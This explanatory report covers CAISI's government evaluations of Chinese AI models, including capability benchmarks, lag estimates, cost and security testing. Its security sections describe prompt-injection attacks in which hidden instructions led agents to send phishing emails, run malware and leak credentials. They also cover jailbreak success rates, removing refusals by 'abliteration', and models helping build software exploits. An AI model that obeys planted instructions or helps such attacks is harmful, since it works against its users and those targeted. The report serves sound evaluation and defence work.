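# CAISI's Evaluations of Chinese AI Models

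## The reports and how CAISI tests the models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a US government office that tests commercial AI models. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Department of Commerce's measurement and standards agency. Between September 2025 and September 2026, CAISI published six reports on models from three Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models) and Z.ai (which makes the GLM models). CAISI calls these PRC models, after the People's Republic of China. In every report it compares them with American models on some measure of ability, and in some it also compares price, resistance to attack, political censorship or popularity.

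### Origin and mandate

CAISI used to be the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST set up under the Biden administration. The institute drafted guidelines and, with its British counterpart, tested new models before their release. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it under its new name, according to NIST's list of the center's news. In slides from that month, NIST (2025) described the center as industry's main government contact for testing and joint research, and said it would stay inside NIST.

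How much changed besides the name is debatable. MacKenzie wrote in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the old institute's core mission was simply continuing. The duties do have a different emphasis, though. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists among them guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technologies by foreign governments and ensuring US dominance of international AI standards. Lutnick had said at an awards ceremony on 27 May that people wanted somewhere to go to learn whether anyone had checked a model, and that the government was "not going to regulate it".

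CAISI evaluates Chinese models under America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI policy program of July 2025. The administration directed CAISI to study frontier models from the PRC, meaning the most capable models of their time, and to publish its evaluations. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the announcement of the first report, describes the rest of the assignment. CAISI is to assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. It is also to look for security weaknesses in adversaries' systems and for "malign foreign influence" from their use.

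In the same announcement, NIST calls CAISI a key element in its efforts to secure American leadership in AI. CAISI therefore has a stake in how American models compare with the Chinese models it tests. This is a good reason to want its method published, though not a reason to disbelieve its scores. CAISI has published a fair amount of the method.

The office has since changed its name again, and by November 2026 its page was titled NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The page's list of duties used "SI" in place of "AI" throughout. *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the federal government had by then adopted "super intelligence" as its term for artificial intelligence, which some experts call more aspirational than accurate. All six reports on PRC models came out under the name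 CAISI.

### The six reports

Every PRC model with its own report is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its weights (the numbers adjusted during training) and run the model on their own machines. The leading American models are mostly closed, so their developers keep the weights and sell access. Open weights make CAISI's work on the Chinese models possible, because CAISI can examine them without cooperation from DeepSeek or Z.ai.

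| Date | Model | Developer | Length | Subjects tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | DeepSeek | Full report with appendices | Capability, cost, security, censorship, adoption |
| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Short web page | Capability, censorship, adoption |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Web page with appendix | Capability, cost |
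| 8 July 2026 (published 17 July) | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 21 pages | Capability, agent security, safeguards against misuse |
| 23 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Web page | Cyber only, with the UK AI Security Institute |
| 17 September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Web page | Cyber only |

In early December 2026 NIST listed no later report on a PRC model.

No later CAISI report has covered as many subjects as the first. CAISI covered cost once more, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and security again for GLM-5.2. It last covered censorship and adoption in its report on Kimi K2 Thinking, so it has no report on either subject for any PRC model of 2026, although both are part of its assignment. NIST also says the center should look for backdoors and other covert behavior, but the subjects in the table do not include a search for them.

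The two latest reports deal with offensive cyber skill, plausibly because testing it is urgent. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, an American competitor of Z.ai, describes GLM-5.3 as able to build complete software exploits on its own. A month's delay may be unacceptable for a test of that ability, though acceptable for a test of Chinese Communist Party talking points.

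Some models' results appear in reports on other models. When CAISI tested the security and safeguards of GLM-5.2, it also tested DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 for comparison. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking includes censorship test results for Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B. Neither Kimi K2.6 nor the Qwen model has its own report.

The reports also differ in how quickly CAISI produced them. CAISI published its report on Kimi K2 Thinking about five weeks after the model's release, and its report on Kimi K3 one week after. CAISI (2026) finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, about three weeks after the model's release, and published it on 17 July. The document is dated 8 July but gives Z.ai's stock-market value as of 17 July, so it was still being edited after the date it bears. NIST updated the Kimi K3 page as late as 12 August. CAISI described the results of the first report as preliminary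 and said that including a model was not an endorsement of it, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*.

### Benchmarks, reference models and agents

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GPQA-Diamond, which CAISI uses often, consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics that experts answer correctly and most non-experts get wrong. The questions in a public benchmark like this one may end up in the text a developer uses to train its next model, in which case a high score partly reflects memorization.

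To address this, CAISI adds held-out benchmarks, whose tasks stay private. The main one is PortBench, which CAISI built itself. The model receives a command-line program in one programming language and has to rewrite it in another, and its score is the share of hidden test cases that the new version passes. A drawback is that outsiders cannot inspect the tasks. CAISI (2026) said in its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro that it planned to publish an in-depth description of PortBench, but the GLM-5.2 report two months later still had only a few lines on it.

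The choice of benchmarks can decide the result of a comparison. CAISI states in the V4 Pro report that it committed to its overall set in advance and did not pick benchmarks by their results. However, the set has changed from report to report. CAISI used Cybench and CVE-Bench for Kimi K2 Thinking's cyber scores, but by July 2026 it listed both as "historical". It also used a larger set of censorship questions for Kimi K2 Thinking than it had for the DeepSeek models, and warned readers not to compare the two sets of scores directly. Readers can therefore safely compare two models in different rows of the table only where CAISI ran both on the same version of the same test.

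A reference model is an American model that CAISI runs on the same tests as a PRC model, for comparison. The first report used GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and the open-weight gpt-oss from OpenAI, and Opus 4 from Anthropic. CAISI used GPT-5, gpt-oss and Opus 4 again for Kimi K2 Thinking, then moved to newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6, for DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. "Behind the US" in that report therefore means behind newer models than it does in the two reports of 2025.

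An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a command line or an email account, to complete a task. On SWE-Bench Verified, for example, the agent gets a real software repository and a description of a reported bug. It has to find and change the relevant code, and CAISI then runs tests on the result.

### How CAISI runs a model

The appendix to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the fullest recent account of the procedure. CAISI first downloads the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and loads them onto cloud servers it controls. It did not send questions to Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own paid interface, or to any other company that hosts their models. CAISI also ran its 2025 DeepSeek tests on local copies of the weights, according to *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025).

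Large models often come in a full version and a compressed, or "quantized", version, which needs less memory because it uses fewer bits for each number. CAISI tested the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 rather than the 16-bit one because Z.ai appears to serve the 8-bit version to its users.

CAISI then applies the settings that the developer recommends. These include how much text the model can take in at once, how much randomness goes into its choice of words, the standing instructions it receives and how long it may reason before it answers. For the mathematics benchmarks, for example, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that specifies the format of the answer. Without it, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower, so an evaluator who wanted a PRC model to look bad could have left the prompt out.

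As a check, CAISI tries to reproduce some of the developer's published scores. For GLM-5.2 it reproduced Z.ai's results on GPQA-Diamond and on AIME 2026, a mathematics test. For V4 Pro it reproduced only DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond result. If the scores match, the model is probably running as its developer intended, and for GLM-5.2 the match also suggests that compression has done little harm. The check is sensible but limited, because both tests consist of questions with short answers and could miss a fault that appears only when a model uses tools over hundreds of steps. CAISI's reports rely heavily on such long tasks.

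For tasks that need an agent, CAISI runs the models in the same framework, the standard ReAct agent in Inspect, a software package for running evaluations. In a ReAct agent, the model reasons about what to do, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats the cycle. CAISI also limits the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, for each task. The limit is one million "weighted tokens" for PortBench and for CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking puzzles, and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified.

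In the weighted total, each token the model writes counts in full, each unique input token counts 23%, and all input, including repeats, counts a further 2%. Repeats are common because an agent usually rereads the whole history of the task at every step. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and reads 200,000 unique tokens, and rereading brings its total input to 8 million. Its weighted total is 100,000 + 46,000 + 160,000 = 306,000 tokens, well under the limit for SWE-Bench Verified.

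Using a common agent framework and token budget makes comparisons between models within a report fairer, but it also makes CAISI's scores harder to compare with other evaluators' scores. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than those of other evaluators, and says the likely causes are the system prompt, agent framework and token budget. A developer can tune all of these to its own model. The same budget also doesn't suit every model equally well, because a model that reasons at length before each step will use it up sooner.

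CAISI cannot download the closed American models, so it relies on the companies to run them properly. It reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, with some of those models' safeguards switched off for the GLM-5.2 capability tests. CAISI runs the Chinese models itself, and any mistake in the set-up would count against them. Its main protection against this is to reproduce published scores.

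Kimi K3 was an exception to the usual procedure. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The two institutes wrote that they ran only a selection of cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", which they did not explain. They used a simulated attack on a company network and ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks in which a model tries to turn a known flaw in browser software into a working attack. Their estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench and has a wider margin of error than the estimates for other models.

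### What self-hosting leaves out

CAISI runs the weights itself, so its results do not cover products built around them, such as DeepSeek's phone app or Z.ai's paid service. CAISI warns that tests of the companies' own interfaces might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A company can filter the model's inputs and outputs, or change its standing instructions at any time. For instance, a filter in an app could withhold political answers that the model would otherwise give, and CAISI's censorship score would not reflect this.

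The results also don't show whether users' data goes to China, which is perhaps the most familiar worry about Chinese AI. Someone who types a question into a developer's app sends it to servers that the developer has chosen. The company and the laws that apply to it determine what is kept and who can demand to see it. When CAISI runs the same model on its own servers, its questions never reach the developer. A model's security score, whether low like DeepSeek V3.1's or high, is therefore no evidence about whether the developer passes on its users' data.

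A business that instead downloads the weights and runs them on its own hardware sends nothing to the developer in ordinary use. Its set-up is close to CAISI's, so the findings on hijacking, censorship and capability apply fairly directly. Customers of an outside hosting company are somewhere in between. Their host may have chosen a more heavily compressed version or added its own filters, and they would need to know whether it had done either before relying on CAISI's numbers.

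## Tests of capability and cost

### The 2025 scores

For its first report, CAISI ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. The best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every one. According to NIST, the gaps were widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. Tom's Hardware (2025) noted that CAISI had not tested V3.2, a newer model DeepSeek released the same week as the report.

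The scores on individual benchmarks are more mixed than this summary suggests. CAISI listed eight of them in its report on Kimi K2 Thinking. The best American model led V3.1 by 30 and 33.5 percentage points on the two cyber benchmarks. It led by 12 points on SWE-Bench Verified (66.7% to 54.8%), solving 22% more tasks, and by about one point on the general-knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

"The best American model" here means GPT-5 or Opus 4, whichever did better on a given test. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on three of the eight benchmarks, GPQA and both mathematics tests. It also beat gpt-oss on every benchmark except the two cyber tests. Since gpt-oss was the only American open-weight model in the comparison, a company that wanted to run a model on its own hardware had no obvious reason to prefer the American one for its ability. The research group Epoch AI rates V3.1 and gpt-oss about equal on an index that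 combines many benchmarks.

Kimi K2 Thinking did a little better again. It beat gpt-oss on seven of the eight benchmarks. On SMT 2025, a set of problems from a Stanford mathematics tournament, it scored 93.1% to GPT-5's 91.8%, but the test has only 58 problems, so the gap is less than one problem and is best treated as a tie. CAISI called the model a modest improvement on V3.1, and it remained well behind GPT-5 and Opus 4 in software engineering.

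### A single score for ability

In 2026 CAISI began to combine its benchmark results into one estimate of each model's ability, using Item Response Theory (IRT). Psychologists developed IRT for exams, to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty from right and wrong answers alone. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is the logistic function of the difference between them:

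p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model solves the task half the time. A statistical program finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. In its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI fitted 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each of five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain.

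CAISI reports ability on an Elo scale, like the one for chess ratings, on which a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the report, scored 1260. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5 has odds of about 14 to 1, so it solves the task about 93% of the time. On a task that V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds 99.6% of the time, so a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in scores on easy tests.

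The factor of 14 applies to a single task. Gaps on whole benchmarks look smaller because a benchmark usually includes some tasks that both models can solve and some that neither can.

CAISI chose the simplest version of IRT, which places every model on a single scale of ability. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking therefore gets an average, which depends on how much of each the suite contains. CAISI's margin of error for V4 Pro, 28 points either way, does not account for the effect of using this version.

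### From ability to months

CAISI estimates how far Chinese models lag behind American ones by plotting each model's score against its release date. It fits one straight line to the American frontier models, those more able than any earlier American model, and another to the Chinese ones. The American line is roughly 8 months ahead. Comparing individual models gives the same gap, since V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, released in August 2025.

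The lag is shorter for GLM-5.2, at six months. CAISI found the model, released in June 2026, level overall with GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Some of the two-month gain since April may well come from a change of tests. The 15 benchmarks behind GLM-5.2's overall score include ExploitBench, which is new, and leave out ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which V4 Pro had done badly. GLM-5.2 did better than V4 Pro in cyber, but the two scored within a few points of each other on all seven of the software, science and mathematics tests that CAISI gave both. On PortBench, CAISI's private programming test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and V4 Pro 43.8%, a difference well within the margin of error.

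This kind of lag measures how long ago the United States had a model as good as China's best today. The pseudonymous newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes it from a forward-looking gap, the time China will need to match today's best American model. The forward gap can be much longer if the leader has just made a large advance. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations in April 2026, and scaling01 projected that Moonshot AI and Z.ai would match it in late December, almost nine months later. GLM-5.2's equality with GPT-5.2 does not show how far it trails Mythos Preview, which scored 80.1% on PortBench, nearly twice GLM-5.2's score.

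### The dispute over DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek published its own benchmark results with V4 Pro. CAISI interpreted those results as showing that the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. In CAISI's own tests, its capability was close to that of GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

DeepSeek's own claim was more modest. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reported that the model fell marginally short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on reasoning tests, suggesting a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months". On agent tasks, DeepSeek's internal tests put it close to Opus 4.5, an older model than Opus 4.6. The disagreement is therefore between a lag of three to six months and one of eight months. *DeepSeek V4*, a review in the ChinaTalk newsletter, favored the longer estimate, but only on the ground that the lag "feels further" than DeepSeek admits.

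The two sides mostly agree where they ran the same test. handyai, in *Model Drop*, lists DeepSeek's scores as 90.1% on GPQA-Diamond, where CAISI measured 90%, and 80.6% on SWE-Bench Verified, where CAISI, with its different set-up, measured 74%. What separates the two accounts is mainly the choice of tests, as CAISI's scores show:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
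| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | 79% | 63% | no result | 46% |
| PortBench (private) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated from part of the test) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
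| SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| **Estimated ability** | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine tests (FrontierScience and the three in mathematics) and came within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond. It trailed by a wide margin on ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the hacking puzzles of CTF-Archive-Diamond. CAISI estimates that the two models are 199 points apart, but an evaluator who used only the bottom five rows of the table would have called them equal.

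CAISI has good reasons for including the top rows. DeepSeek cannot have trained on PortBench and is unlikely to have trained on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private tasks, which only a few outside parties may have seen. CAISI had also fixed its overall suite in advance.

V4 Pro drops from 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified to 44% on the private PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, drops by a similar amount, from 73% to 41%, so the table does not support the claim that V4 Pro's public scores are inflated. PortBench may be harder, and better at separating the strongest models from the rest. V4 Pro also did badly on the hacking puzzles, even though they are public. A weakness at long or unfamiliar tasks would explain these scores at least as well as memorization would.

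CAISI's figure is still open to reasonable objections. The suite covers only five domains. It has no test of working with very long documents, for example, and DeepSeek reports that V4 Pro outperforms Gemini 3.1 Pro on academic benchmarks of that skill. Weighting the domains equally also gives some single tests a lot of influence. ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract-reasoning test in the table, accounts for a fifth of the total. Fixing the suite in advance rules out cherry-picking after the fact, but the chosen tests could still happen to suit American models.

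Outsiders also cannot check the calculation by redoing it with other weights, because PortBench is private and the V4 Pro report gives scores for only four of the 35 models in the fit. CAISI promised a fuller account of the method, and the GLM-5.2 report has one page on it.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that CAISI's chart shows the American lead growing over time, while an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis shows it staying roughly constant. The article adds that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". Even if it does, the discrepancy could equally come from differences between the two suites of tests. Analysts at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) shared CAISI's view of V4 Pro, and thought the model was consistent with an American lead of about seven months that may be growing.

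### Other estimates of the gap

Epoch AI's index is the most useful outside check, because it also uses IRT but draws on different benchmarks. Unlike CAISI's version, it allows some benchmarks to separate strong models from weak ones more sharply than others. In Epoch AI's data from 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, close to CAISI's figure of eight, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

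More recent estimates of the lag are mostly shorter. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that it had averaged four months since January. Epoch AI was comparing open-weight models with closed ones, so its estimate is only a rough guide to the gap between the countries.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) compared the model's results with the official estimate from the spring, and the newsletter Interconnects estimated that the American lead had shrunk from 6–9 months to perhaps 3–5. CAISI has no overall figure for Kimi K3 because it and UK AISI tested only the model's cyber skills.

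scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's lag on two indexes with the same method. On the Artificial Analysis index it was 1.2 to 1.6 months, and on Epoch's, from preliminary results, 4.4 to 5.3 months. The model was the same and the calculations were a day or so apart, yet one answer is more than three times the other. scaling01 prefers Epoch's index, because agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the other one, which also takes no account of how difficult or informative each benchmark is. thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, noted that the model's preliminary score on Epoch's index lies exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. If that holds, Kimi K3 was about as good as one should have expected, and the excitement in July owed a good deal to which leaderboards people were looking at.

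| Estimate by | Chinese model or period | Lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average | Epoch's index |
| CAISI | V4 Pro, April 2026 | about 8 months | 16 benchmarks, some private |
| DeepSeek-AI | V4 Pro, April 2026 | 3 to 6 months | Reasoning benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | about 6 months, from release dates | 15 benchmarks, one private |
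| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | Epoch's index, preliminary |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months | Artificial Analysis index |

Some publications give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) reported 2.7%, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave about 3% in October, "the lowest on record". These figures do not contradict a lag of several months, because two models can score the same on one benchmark and still differ in overall capability. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on PUMaC 2024, but CAISI puts them 460 points apart overall.

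There is also no consensus that the gap is shrinking. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could be as long as nine months, citing export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

The evidence suggests that the best Chinese models of 2026 were some months behind the best American ones, probably four to eight on broad measures of ability. It is too coarse to show whether CAISI overstated V4 Pro's lag by two months.

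### What the models cost

CAISI's findings on cost reversed between 2025 and 2026. In September 2025, NIST announced that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. The evidence was a single comparison, in which an American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance across the 13 benchmarks. NIST's announcement did not name the American model, but Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5-mini, the smaller and cheaper version of OpenAI's flagship.

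In May 2026, CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. CAISI gave no overall average this time, so the 35% has no exact counterpart.

CAISI measures the cost of finished work, which is more informative than the price per token. It takes the tasks that both models solved, counts the tokens each model used on them and multiplies by the developer's list prices. For a million tokens, the prices in May were:

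| | New input | Repeated input (from cache) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | $1.74 | $0.0145 | $3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | $0.075 | $4.50 |

Neither model has the lower price for every type of token, so which one is cheaper depends on the task. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens, reads 200,000 new ones and rereads 7.8 million from the cache. This costs about $0.81 with V4 Pro and $1.19 with GPT-5.4 mini, mostly because DeepSeek charges so little for cached input. On a short question with 1,000 tokens of input and 10,000 of output, V4 Pro is only 20% cheaper. If it needs 50% more output tokens to reach the same answer, it becomes 18% more expensive.

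CAISI's method leaves out the cost of tasks a model fails, which customers also pay for. In 2026 it also left out PortBench, because it could not yet handle that benchmark's partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2, because GPT-5.4 mini's run had technical problems. DeepSeek's list prices apply to DeepSeek's own service. A company that runs V4 Pro itself, as CAISI did, pays for hardware instead, and its costs could be quite different.

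The choice of American model matters more than any of this. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The two models are close in ability, with GPT-5.4 mini scoring 749 points and V4 Pro 800. The 2025 pairing also seems fair to DeepSeek, since Epoch AI's index rates GPT-5-mini somewhat above V3.1. For a buyer who needs no more ability than V3.1 or V4 Pro offers, small American models are the relevant comparison.

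The filter on token prices is harder to defend. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, argues that the right measure is cost per task, because a model with expensive tokens may need far fewer of them. CAISI uses cost per task to compare the two models but filters candidates for the American one by token price, so it could have excluded a model that was cheaper per task.

Comparisons with the American flagships show much larger price gaps. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* (2026) reported in August that the same amount of output cost 28 cents from V4 Flash, DeepSeek's smaller model, and $25 from Opus 4.8. OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's new AI model is by far the cheapest of well-known models* cites figures from Artificial Analysis of 3 cents per test for V4 Flash, $1.86 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $3.15 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Kimi K3, another Chinese model, cost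 86 cents, nearly 30 times as much as V4 Flash, so a single cost figure for "Chinese models" would be misleading.

Prices also change faster than CAISI reports on them. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model for high-volume work, by 80%, three weeks after launch. CAISI has published no cost comparison since May.

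## Tests of security and offensive cyber skill

CAISI runs three kinds of security tests. Hijacking tests measure whether an attacker can make a model act against its own user, safeguard tests measure whether the model will help a user who means harm, and cyber tests measure how well the model can attack computer systems. These need to be considered separately because they involve risks to different people. A company that runs an easily hijacked agent endangers mainly itself and its customers, while weak safeguards endanger whoever the user wants to attack. Cyber skill is useful to defenders as well as attackers, and a model with strong cyber skills can still be hard to hijack.

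### Hijacking

An agent usually receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single input. CAISI explains that an attacker can exploit this by hiding instructions in an email, file or website that the agent will read. If the agent follows them, it carries out the attacker's task instead of the user's.

For its September 2025 report on DeepSeek, CAISI planted malicious instructions for AI agents in a simulated environment. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents running on American frontier models. According to NIST, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and passed on users' login credentials.

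A ratio of 12 could mean 12% against 1% or 96% against 8%, so the underlying rates matter. Ticong reports that agents running on R1, the older version of R1-0528, tried to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. V3.1 produced phishing emails in 48% of hijack attempts in one set of tests, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. An agent that follows instructions in a stranger's email a third or half of the time is not fit to manage an inbox. Even a 4% rate is a concern, because an attacker can try more than once.

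CAISI's July 2026 results for GLM-5.2 were very different, with none of the attacks ever hijacking the model. The test, HijackEval, puts the agent in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar events and documents. CAISI used four malicious tasks and hid the instructions in each of the three kinds of data. For every combination of model, task and hiding place, it tried 31 publicly known attacks on practice cases, chose the most effective one and tested it on new cases.

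A developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public, so CAISI also used an automated system that searches for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand more rounds of these attacks than the other open-weight models and fewer than the closed American ones. The evidence is thinner because this part of the test covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs per model. CAISI says GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models.

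A model can score zero against public attacks and still be unsafe. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models and succeeded at least once against each. The success rate varied sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the more robust models also tended to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. Many old public attacks were presumably written against less robust models, so they may be a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do to GLM-5.2.

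DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 did worse than GLM-5.2 in these tests. This means that not all Chinese models are poor at resisting hijacking, and the 2025 figures for DeepSeek are not a reliable guide to GLM-5.2.

### Jailbreaks and refusals

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer a request that it would otherwise refuse. When CAISI used a common jailbreak in 2025, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models. Fortune (2025) reported that in an earlier test, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on DeepSeek R1, which blocked none of them. Other leading models showed at least partial resistance.

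CAISI wrote 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks and gave them to GLM-5.2 with and without a jailbreak. For each model it tested, CAISI chose the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way. CAISI also found that the jailbreaks tended to reduce the amount of relevant detail in the answers, so even a successful one may have been of little use.

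GLM-5.2 never refused in ten exercises in which CAISI had an agent build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed, up to 300, before it refused or its safeguards blocked it. Security professionals have legitimate reasons to do this work, and the exercises mentioned no malicious motive. But an attacker who leaves out the motive can get the same help, which makes the model's refusals of openly malicious questions much less reassuring.

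Z.ai's GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other PRC models but much more often, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI scored the answers for compliance and detail but not accuracy, so the results don't show whether the answers would help anyone do harm.

### Safeguards on and off

The comparison with American models depends on which safeguards were running. Model-level safeguards, the refusals that developers train into a model, were active for every model in the GLM-5.2 report. System-level safeguards are separate programs, such as filters that screen requests. In the hijacking and safeguard tests, CAISI left these on for Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5, as they are in public use, and added none to GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K2.6. In the capability tests, it switched off the American models' filters because refusals would hide what a model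 can do.

The main argument for this arrangement is that it matches what people get. Someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets the weights without a filter, while someone who buys access to GPT-5.5 also gets OpenAI's filters. This is the most relevant comparison for misuse, since an attacker can choose whichever version has the fewest obstacles.

The argument against the safeguard comparison is that CAISI tested finished American products against bare Chinese weights. The results cannot show whether OpenAI and Anthropic trained their models to refuse better than Z.ai did, or whether the filters explain the difference. CAISI could have separated these explanations by also running the safeguard tests on the American models with their filters off, a configuration it already had for the capability tests. Including an American open-weight model would also have helped, but all the American models in these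 tests were closed.

The objection is stronger for hijacking than for misuse. A business that runs GLM-5.2 for its own staff wants protection from hijackers and can add its own filter, so CAISI's figures may understate how safe a careful business could be. Someone who runs the model to attack others has no reason to add a filter.

Such a person can also remove a model's safeguards. CAISI warns that people can circumvent any safeguard on a model they host themselves, for instance through "abliteration", which modifies the weights to remove the tendency to refuse. It tested no models altered in this way and describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the models. GLM-5.2's good record on malicious questions therefore applies to the model as Z.ai published it, and its safeguards offer little protection against a skilled attacker.

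Switching the filters off in the capability tests is the right way to find out which country's developers are ahead. But the public cannot use Opus 4.8 without its filters, while anyone can use all of the skill measured in GLM-5.2. The difference in how useful the two models are to a criminal is therefore smaller than the difference in their scores.

### How CAISI measures cyber skill

CAISI's 2025 comparison relied partly on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles on which GPT-5 scored 74% and V3.1 40%. CAISI later reviewed transcripts and found three instances of GPT-5 finding a Cybench answer online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Three tasks out of 40 would be worth at most 7.5 percentage points, so these answers could account for only a small part of GPT-5's 34-point lead.

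The main test since July 2026 has been ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The test has 16 markers of progress, from reaching the faulty code and crashing the program up to "arbitrary code execution", making the program run whatever the attacker wants. The score is the share of all markers that the model reaches.

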